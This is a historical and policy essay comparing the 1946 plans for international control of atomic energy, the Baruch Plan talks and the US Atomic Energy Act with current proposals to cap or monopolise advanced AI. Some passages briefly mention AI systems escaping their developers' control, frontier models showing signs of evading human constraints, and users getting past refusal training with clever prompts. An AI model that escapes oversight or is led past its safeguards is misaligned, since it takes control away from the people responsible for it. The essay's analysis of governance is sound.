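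The proposal meant building plants in the Soviet Union that could produce bomb material, when the country had none. The consultants addressed this openly, writing that as long as all such plants were in the United States, other nations had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. Their plan therefore left the major powers able to make bombs, but gave all of them the same long start-up time. A state that had secretly trained bomb designers and equipped a workshop before seizing its plants would have needed less time than its rivals, and a country with no plants would have had to rely on others to respond.

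### Stages, and who would move first

Acheson's committee wanted the United States to give up its monopoly gradually. The committee's letter described four stages of disclosure. During the talks at the United Nations, the Americans would reveal what other delegates needed to judge whether the plan could work. They would share most of the remaining science when governments set up the Authority, and industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants. They would disclose the design of the bomb last, when the Authority took over research on explosives.

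The committee estimated that the first disclosures might take up to a year off a five-year programme in a country that already had the industry, the scientists and the uranium. It doubted that any such country existed apart from Britain and Canada. The consultants thought that nobody could give a reliable figure without knowing the rival's plans. They also noted that much of the information was already public, and that a committee of wartime laboratory heads had recommended releasing the rest eventually, even without an agreement. The disclosures would probably have saved the Soviet Union less time than the committee estimated, because Soviet spies had sent Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after the consultants finished their report, without any disclosures under the plan.

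Physical control would begin with raw materials, then extend to production plants and finally to explosives. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit foreign geologists at the start, while the United States still had its plants and bombs. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The committee wrote in its letter that production would have to stop at some stage, but not necessarily when the United States proposed the plan or when the Authority began operating. The American government would choose the date in light of world events.

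The consultants left the timetable to negotiation because they thought it might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the plan worked. They separated these questions too sharply, since the timetable determined which country would be at risk during the transition. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position in atomic weapons if the effort collapsed at any point. Soviet readers could infer that their own country would be at a disadvantage. Hatz collects lessons from AI researchers, including one from Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

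### Denaturing, enforcement and the existing bombs

The licensed power reactors looked safe because their fissile material could be denatured, or mixed with another isotope of the same element that spoils it for bombs but not for reactors. As with natural uranium, chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes again. The added isotope is uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, so it tends to start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully compressed.

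The published report left out the details because they were secret, and some of the public mistook denaturing for a complete solution. Groves called together leading scientists from the project, and on 9 April 1946 the State Department (1946) released a correction signed by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. They explained that a state could undo denaturing with a smaller plant of the Oak Ridge type. Building the plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but if the plant already existed, the delay might be only months. A bomb would still be possible with some denatured materials, though it would be much weaker. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as one part of a larger system.

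Their warning proved right for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains far more plutonium-240 than weapon designers prefer. Denaturing worked better for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium containing only a few per cent uranium-235, which must be enriched further before anyone can make a bomb from it. The failure with plutonium would have weakened the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but not ruined it. Power reactors that ran on plutonium would have been reclassified as dangerous, and the Authority would have owned more than half of the industry. The consultants had given denaturing as an example of a judgment that might have to change.

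A more serious weakness was that the plan hardly discussed international enforcement, although the consultants wrote that no system of security held any real hope without it. They wrote that a clear danger signal would allow other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action, but did not specify what the action would be or who would decide on it. They suggested the Security Council as a possible overseer of the Authority, although the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto the Council's decisions. The spread of plants among countries was itself a means of enforcement, since a threatened power could take over the plants on its own territory without waiting for a vote. This would deter a great power from seizing a plant, but would do little for a small state whose neighbour had opened a secret mine. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American plan at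 the United Nations, later insisted on punishments that no state could veto.

The consultants were also vague about the bombs that the United States already had. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons. The United States would give up its stockpile before then, on a schedule that governments had yet to negotiate. The consultants left open whether the Authority would dismantle the bombs or keep them and become the world's only nuclear power.

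### Proposals to own or halt advanced AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the Acheson–Lilienthal idea. Under what it calls an International Monopoly, nobody could build transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some area of society, without the participation of one international body. The body might control the supply of advanced chips, as the Authority would have controlled uranium, and keep its training methods secret. Countries could still do much of the coding and data analysis themselves. As with a secret mine under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, inspectors would not need to determine whether a state was using a dangerous capability for a permitted purpose, because no state would be allowed to have that capability.

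Emery-Xu and his co-authors think a monopoly might arise more naturally in AI than in nuclear technology. Large developers have advantages over small ones, so a project that pooled the resources of several major powers might get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. But a state could capture the international body, or the body could itself seize power, and poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. They suggest putting its computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. They consider it too early to say which form of control would work best for AI, but they think the most feasible is non-proliferation, in which a few states keep the technology and deny it to the rest, because it has a strong precedent and would not require powerful states to give anything up.

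Some proposals would give the monopoly to one group of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. This is closer to the Trust than to the Authority, and China would object to it for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the American monopoly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. They list several recent proposals for a truly international monopoly, including a 2026 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, and expect them to meet some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

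Other proposals would stop the dangerous work instead of transferring it to a new owner. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to train R1. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition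 would also restrict research into better training methods.

The draft treats a joint global project as only one of several conditions that might let governments lift the restrictions. The danger it describes differs from that of 1946. A plutonium reactor would have been less dangerous in international hands because the main risk was what a national owner might do with the plutonium. Scher and his co-authors fear a system that escapes the control of whoever builds it, and they argue that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to prevent this. A monopoly would relieve developers of the pressure to hurry, which is a strong argument for it, but they would still not know how to keep such a system under control.

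The consultants of 1946 would probably have criticised the draft for a different reason, since they believed that an agency with only police duties would soon fail to recognise new dangers. A worldwide halt to research would give the inspectors less to keep up with, but they would still have to recognise whatever a secret project had invented. A joint project could give them colleagues working on the same problems.

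In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke considers how a limit on AI should end. He finds that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

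Four months is much less than the year or more that the consultants expected after a seizure. A state that seized a finished data centre could start training a forbidden model almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

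The other proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that there would be no single global regulator, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. New data centres might be built in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have given each great power plants that it could seize, whereas *AI 2040* would put each power's computers within its rival's reach. This suits a technology that a state can misuse as soon as it has seized it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make computing visible to governments but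 contains no actual decision procedures, a gap much like the one in the 1946 plan.

### Whether AI has a line of its own

Computing power is the best candidate for a line between safe and dangerous AI. Scher et al. would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors who found a larger unmonitored cluster would not need to ask what it was for, just as the Authority would not have needed to ask about the mine. Some work, such as joint research on AI safety, is clearly on the safe side. Rendall et al. think this research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and note that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

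The line would soon be too high, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when governments signed the agreement would need fewer than 10²² about four years and three months later, and anyone could train it without permission. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. No comparable discovery has let anyone make an atomic bomb without uranium or thorium.

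AI also has no good equivalent of denatured fuel. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round this with a clever prompt, whereas a state would have needed a new plant and at least a year to restore denatured uranium. A company that keeps the model weights and offers access only over the internet is in a somewhat better position because, like the Authority with its leased fuel, it remains the owner and can cut off a customer.

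Limiting only the training of AI models is enough only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher et al. warn that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. By October 2026, Rendall et al. had described the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as "crucial", so limiting training alone is probably already insufficient. Inspectors would then have to determine whether a data centre's chips were being used to serve ordinary customers or to design the next model. That would require them to judge the operator's intentions, which the consultants of 1946 had tried to make unnecessary.

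## The Baruch Plan and the failed negotiations at the United Nations

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan left its hardest political questions to the negotiators. On 18 March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to negotiate for the United States. Baruch presented an altered plan to the UNAEC in June. The Soviet delegate answered with a plan that took the steps in the opposite order, and the two sides failed to reach agreement in more than three years of talks.

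### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress would trust, because many members feared that the administration would give away the bomb. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the House of Representatives, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. Baruch had already promised in writing that the United States would sign nothing and reveal nothing until safeguards existed, and that Congress would have to approve any agreement.

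Baruch knew little about atomic energy, and neither did most of the business friends he appointed to help him. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him. One of his associates, the banker John Hancock, was glad to do without the scientists, whom he thought too inflexible for politics. Baruch also resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, since it threatened to make him a "messenger boy". Zaidi and Dafoe say this injured pride was one reason he wanted his own plan, and add that Truman soon regretted appointing him.

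### What Baruch changed

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech to the commission's opening session on 14 June, kept the Atomic Development Authority and its monopoly of dangerous plants. His largest change concerned punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work. He suggested that individuals could be held responsible under the principles of the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies were then prosecuting Nazi leaders. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

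Like the consultants, Baruch thought a state might build a bomb within about a year of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants considered a year's warning long enough for other countries to respond, but Baruch's main argument was that it was too short for a debate in the Security Council. Wu suggests that Baruch may also have wanted strict penalties as a substitute for the abolition of all weapons, which he had wanted to propose and Byrnes had refused. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable, but Truman approved them.

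The demand gained the United States very little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other powers would decide whether to go to war regardless of the Security Council's voting rules. The veto could matter more if the violator was a small Soviet ally, but even then other states could act outside the Council. The demand required a major concession from the Soviet Union, which would have to agree in advance that a Council with a pro-American majority could lawfully order a war against it. The United States had insisted on the veto when governments drafted the United Nations Charter, because it would not let others send American troops to war. According to Time, delegates who warmly applauded Baruch's speech called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

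Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his team, doubted that the Authority could manage every uranium mine in the world, and a mining executive warned that international management would upset wages. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term than ownership. States and companies could go on mining, and the Authority would own the uranium and thorium they produced. This weakened one of the best features of the original plan, which was that any mine outside the Authority's control was itself a violation. Under Baruch's version, inspectors would also have to check whether the owners of lawful mines were reporting all of their ore.

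The plan Baruch inherited already included an early survey of Soviet uranium, though Zaidi and Dafoe treat the survey as a central element of his own plan. Baruch gave it prominence by making it one of the Authority's earliest tasks and insisting that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave any country. Without giving any dates, he said that the United States would in return stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its technical knowledge, but only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

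### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require its members to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violations, which the treaty would define as crimes against humanity. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure states obeyed the ban. The Security Council would oversee everything, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

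Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have carried the whole burden of the first three months. The Soviet government would also have judged any Soviet violations. The political scientist Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the proposals "constituted no plan at all", because they stated principles and left the form of control deliberately vague. Baruch had already rejected a ban on its own, arguing that earlier promises to renounce weapons had failed without enforcement.

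Still, Gromyko's plan identified the weakness in Baruch's. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the period in which other countries were submitting to control. The best answer American negotiators found was that the United States would give up its bombs once effective safeguards existed.

### The talks from July to December 1946

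In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the first less than three weeks after the talks opened. Later that month Gromyko told one of the UNAEC's committees that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then set the political questions aside and waited for a report from their scientific committee.

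The scientists reported in October that they found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technically impossible. They had decided not to consider whether it was politically possible. The Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete. Wu criticises the American side for relying too heavily on such technical findings. American officials designed a system that would work before asking whether the Soviet Union could accept it, if they asked at all.

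In a letter to Truman of 23 July, which a history website reprints in part as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace listed what other countries could see the United States doing. It was spending $13 billion on its armed forces, testing and producing atomic bombs, building long-range bombers and seeking air bases around the world. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if the positions were reversed. The letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed him on the 20th. Baruch then accused Wallace of "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the deadlock.

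On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. American officials had expected a softer speech. By then few of them hoped for a treaty, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch still pressed for a decision before the end of the year.

At the end of December the UNAEC voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The vote took place in the commission, where no country had a veto, though some accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place it in the Security Council. Baruch resigned within days, and in his reply Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But any plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could block it there.

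### The Soviet offers of 1947 and the end of the commission

The Security Council debated the report without agreement, and in March 1947 asked the UNAEC to try again. That year the Soviet Union made small concessions. It proposed that international inspectors visit declared atomic facilities at regular intervals, though it would not let them live in the country. It also proposed that the control body make decisions "in appropriate cases" by majority vote, so no single state could block them.

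The commission's majority found the inspection offer inadequate. Inspectors who came only at set times, and mainly to places the host had declared, would have had little chance of finding a secret plant. American officials described the offer as mostly bookkeeping. The voting proposal deserved more attention than it got. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department arms control official, later argued that it could have shifted the debate from the Security Council's veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Wu, like Bechhoefer, blames Baruch for missing this opportunity. But Baruch had left on 4 January 1947, so his successors were responsible for that year's talks.

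The commission's second report, in September 1947, set out the majority's plan in detail. Ten members again voted for it, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. In May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed approval of its reports in the Security Council that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6, and insisted that the talks continue. They stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

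### Who goes first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs and an international body to keep it that way. They could not agree on how to achieve this, because each feared what would happen if the other stopped partway through the process.

Wallace explained the Soviet side of this in his letter, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had "only two cards which she can use in negotiating ...": American ignorance of how far Soviet scientists had got and of how much uranium and thorium the country had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases, yet it wanted to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

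An example with invented numbers shows who would be exposed at each step. Suppose the United States has 10 bombs and makes 10 more a year, while the Soviet Union has none and needs three years to build its first. In the American sequence, surveyors map Soviet uranium during the first year, the Authority takes over all production plants at the end of the second, and the United States gives up its bombs at the end of the third. In the Soviet sequence, the United States destroys its bombs within three months, and governments negotiate inspection afterwards.

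| If the agreement collapses | American bombs | Soviet bombs | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American order, after one year | 20 | 0 | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its mines |
| American order, after two years | 30 | 0 | The Soviet Union, which has also lost control of its plants |
| American order, after three years | 0 | 0 | The United States, if its army is much the smaller |
| Soviet order, after three months | 0 | 0 | The United States, which cannot check for a secret project |
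| Soviet order, after three years without inspection | 0 | 1 | The United States |

Negotiators might try to combine the two orders, so that the United States destroys two bombs each time surveyors finish a fifth of Soviet territory. This would be fairer but still uneven, because a country cannot take back information it has revealed. If the agreement collapsed after two-fifths of the survey, the United States could replace its four destroyed bombs in about five months, but the surveyors would still know where the Soviet mines were.

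American fears about the last stage were also reasonable. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe. Bush warned that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

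A precise timetable might have eased some of these fears. Wallace asked for a treaty with a definite sequence of events, but the commission never wrote one. Its majority proposed that the UNAEC decide when each stage was complete, which would have let the United States and its friends outvote the Soviet Union on when the United States had to give up its bombs. In 1947 the delegates tried to deal separately with the smaller question of what to do with the bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to require their destruction. The Americans replied that the fissile material inside them was the real danger, and the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

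### What inspectors would see

A better timetable would not have solved the problem of inspection. Rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

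According to this argument, an agreement is possible only if each state can safely allow enough access to convince its rival that it is complying. Otherwise, no compromise on inspection will satisfy both, however sincere they are.

In 1946 the Americans needed extensive access to Soviet territory to check that no bombs were being made or hidden there. A secret reactor might be anywhere in the largest country in the world, and a handful of hidden bombs could be decisive once everyone else had disarmed. But the Soviet Union could safely allow very little access. Surveyors free to look for uranium anywhere would also see railways, airfields and arms factories, and would learn how badly the war had damaged the country. American planners already had a list of Soviet cities to bomb, and some Americans openly favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Without atomic weapons, the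 Soviet Union had no sure way to deter such an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Delegates tried to make inspection less intrusive. The commission's second report contained 21 proposals on the subject, some of which would have required inspectors to get a court warrant before searching for secret plants. Warrants could have prevented harassment, but they could not have limited what an inspector noticed on a lawful visit. The Soviet offer of periodic visits would have protected Soviet secrets but left the Americans without the assurance they needed.

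Stalin's government had reasons for secrecy besides military ones. Inspection would have given foreign officials a new right to travel and ask questions in a police state that used prisoners in many of its uranium mines. A more open government with the same army and enemies could have accepted more inspection.

### What Stalin's papers show

Historians can now follow some of the Soviet side of the talks in telegrams from Stalin's personal archive. The historian David Holloway introduces them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Most of the telegrams date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was in New York and reported to Stalin under a code name.

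They show that the Soviet leaders came to accept inspection because they were losing the argument. On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting any mention of control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, adding only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate because it would be temporary.

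Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully, but this does not mean that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and criticising the Baruch Plan helped to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This is one man's recollection, but the programme supports it, because Soviet reactor construction never slowed during the negotiations.

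### Whether there was a chance

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the negotiations fail. Stalin wanted a bomb. Most American officials wanted to keep theirs while war with the Soviet Union remained possible, and expected their monopoly to last for years. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. On this view, a more skilful negotiator than Baruch would also have failed. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. This fits Jane Vaynman's theory of arms control in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to the New Books Network's summary of the book, uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, including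 a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible.

The best evidence for a missed chance at agreement is that the Soviet position softened. In June 1946 Gromyko offered national laws and a committee to study compliance. By November Stalin had approved permanent inspection bodies, and in 1947 his diplomats offered regular visits and some majority voting. American negotiators never tried to find out how much further he would go. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, argued in a 1970 history that the Soviets might have admitted inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as their sphere of influence. Wu calls this claim impossible to prove or disprove.

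The telegrams show Soviet officials adding inspection to answer criticism, which is evidence against the more hopeful reading of these moves. None of the offers would have exposed a secret weapons programme, and Stalin had one. A treaty that prevented the Soviet bomb was therefore almost certainly impossible by the time Baruch spoke. A better American negotiator might still have forced the Soviet Union to accept or refuse a serious offer on inspection by dropping the demand about the veto and proposing a timetable. Baruch's stance let Gromyko spend six months defending the United Nations Charter, which was much easier than defending secrecy.

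### Diplomacy on AI in late 2026

Governments have not yet negotiated about AI as they did about atomic energy in 1946. When Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, which the headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline.

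The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The talks are not specifically about systems that surpass human experts. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government called the talks an AI dialogue in its own statement.

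Chinese official language about AI has become more alarmed since then. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but the party publishes such warnings in *Qiushi* deliberately.

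Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published "We need to draw a line in the sand", in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

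These efforts resemble the declarations of November and December 1945 more than they resemble the Baruch Plan. Governments have agreed to talk and have proposed principles, but neither the United States nor China has offered to give anything up or to admit the other's inspectors. The questions that divided Baruch and Gromyko have therefore not come up. They would come up under the proposed independent checks, once governments had to decide who would do the checking and what those inspectors could see.

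Some campaigners want to go much further, including a group called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. The name is an odd choice for supporters of a treaty. They admire the idea of a strong international body with authority over a dangerous technology, but that idea came from the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, and Baruch's main addition was the disputed provision on the veto.

### Whether the same problems are milder for AI

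The problem of who goes first looks milder for AI in one important respect. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so no first step could demand equal sacrifices from both. The United States and China both have frontier AI, though Chinese developers are some months behind, and both could pause training larger models on the same day. If the agreement collapsed a month later, both could resume from roughly where they had stopped. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength among the changes that might have made a bargain possible in the 1940s.

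The two countries are less equal in compute. Suppose the United States has ten units and China has two. If each gives up half, China still has a fifth as much as the United States. If both accept a limit of two, the United States loses its whole lead and China gives up nothing. A pause in training would also preserve whatever lead the United States had when the pause began. Negotiators would have to agree on terms somewhere between these while the balance kept changing. They would also have to persuade the private companies that own the chips, which have far more money at stake than the mining executives who called on Baruch.

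The final stage would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons in 1946. A government that promises to destroy its bombs has to account for the fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. But a dangerous model's weights fit on a few disks, so inspectors could not be sure that a government had deleted every copy. An agreement would therefore have to control the chips needed to run the model rather than rely on its deletion.

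Inspections of data centres might reveal less about the location of targets than inspections would have in 1946, because satellites can already see the largest data centres. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons to deter an attack on any site that inspectors identified, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1946.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably worse inside a data centre. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors cannot tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing, but if they examine the work itself, they may learn trade and military secrets. They might even obtain the model weights, whereas an inspector at a Soviet reactor could have reported its size and position but not taken the reactor itself.

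## The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946: state ownership and secrecy

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch asked other governments to let an international agency own their atomic plants. The Act made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material in the country and made most knowledge of atomic energy secret from the moment anyone produced it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, calls it the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The only other such statute is the 1954 law that replaced it.

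### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department was the first to have a bill ready, which military lawyers had drafted in the last weeks of the war with help from Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in Congress in October 1945. According to Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, it would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over all forms of atomic energy. Anyone who broke the commission's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Groves, Bush and Conant told the House that only a government body with such sweeping powers could prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, and Oppenheimer did too, with some misgivings.

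Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the May–Johnson bill. Time reported that they thought it reflected the Army's view of the atom as mainly a weapon, while they saw the atom as a frontier of knowledge. The scientists who had come to Washington that autumn to lobby set out to defeat the bill. They found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who, according to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), saw a chance to make atomic energy his own issue. McMahon won the chair of a special Senate committee, held daily hearings, and introduced a rival bill on 20 December. By then, Truman had withdrawn his support for May–Johnson.

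The May–Johnson bill and McMahon's bill both provided for a commission with civilians on it, although people remember the fight as one between civilian and military control. McMahon's bill went further, with five full-time civilian commissioners who would have custody of the weapons. Groves objected to this, to the small military role and to the weak security rules. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

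The two bills differed at least as much over openness. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, denied that this would give away the secret of the bomb. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, she argued that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, but open research could preserve a lead in science.

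### The spy scandal and the secrecy clause

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of a spy ring. The Canadian government kept the case quiet until February 1946, when Groves leaked it to the American press. On 15 February the Canadian prime minister announced that members of "a foreign mission in Ottawa" had obtained secret information. He did not say which mission, but a news report at the time was headlined *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*.

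Groves was not very worried, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But Wellerstein thinks the leak helped Groves, because it wrecked the case against secrecy just as McMahon's committee was finishing its hearings. Some of the scientists' lobbyists tried to head off suspicion. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, William Higinbotham, who ran the Washington office of the Federation of American Scientists, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on an allied group that the Bureau suspected of Communist ties.

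In April the committee rewrote the bill, adding a Military Liaison Committee, which Vandenberg had proposed, and a strict secrecy clause. Fear of spies was one reason for the clause. Quist explains that the senators had also failed to find a workable line between basic science and technical information, and that they thought the Espionage Act of 1917 too weak to protect atomic secrets. The scientists hardly resisted. Their movement had lost momentum, and by then they mainly wanted a law that did not put the military in charge of everything.

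The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House added FBI investigations of everyone with access to secrets, raised the maximum penalty to death, and passed its version on 20 July. A conference of the two chambers kept both changes but removed most of the House's others. On secrecy, the final law was worse for the scientists than the May–Johnson bill they had defeated, which would have let the commission write guidelines and mark documents secret, much as the Army and Navy did.

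### What the government owned

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) divided atomic activities in roughly the way the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had, with an American agency in place of an international one. The new Atomic Energy Commission had to own any plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

| Item | Who could own it | Main conditions |
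|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium ore | Private owners, except for new claims on public land | A licence for each transfer after mining, unless the quantity was trivial |
| Fissile material | The commission only | Researchers, doctors and licensed users could borrow it, but never enough for a bomb |
| Large plants for making fissile material | The commission only | Companies could run them under contract |
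| Small research facilities that made fissile material | Universities and companies | Frequent inspection, and the commission owned whatever they made |
| Atomic weapons | The government only | The president had to approve production at least once a year |

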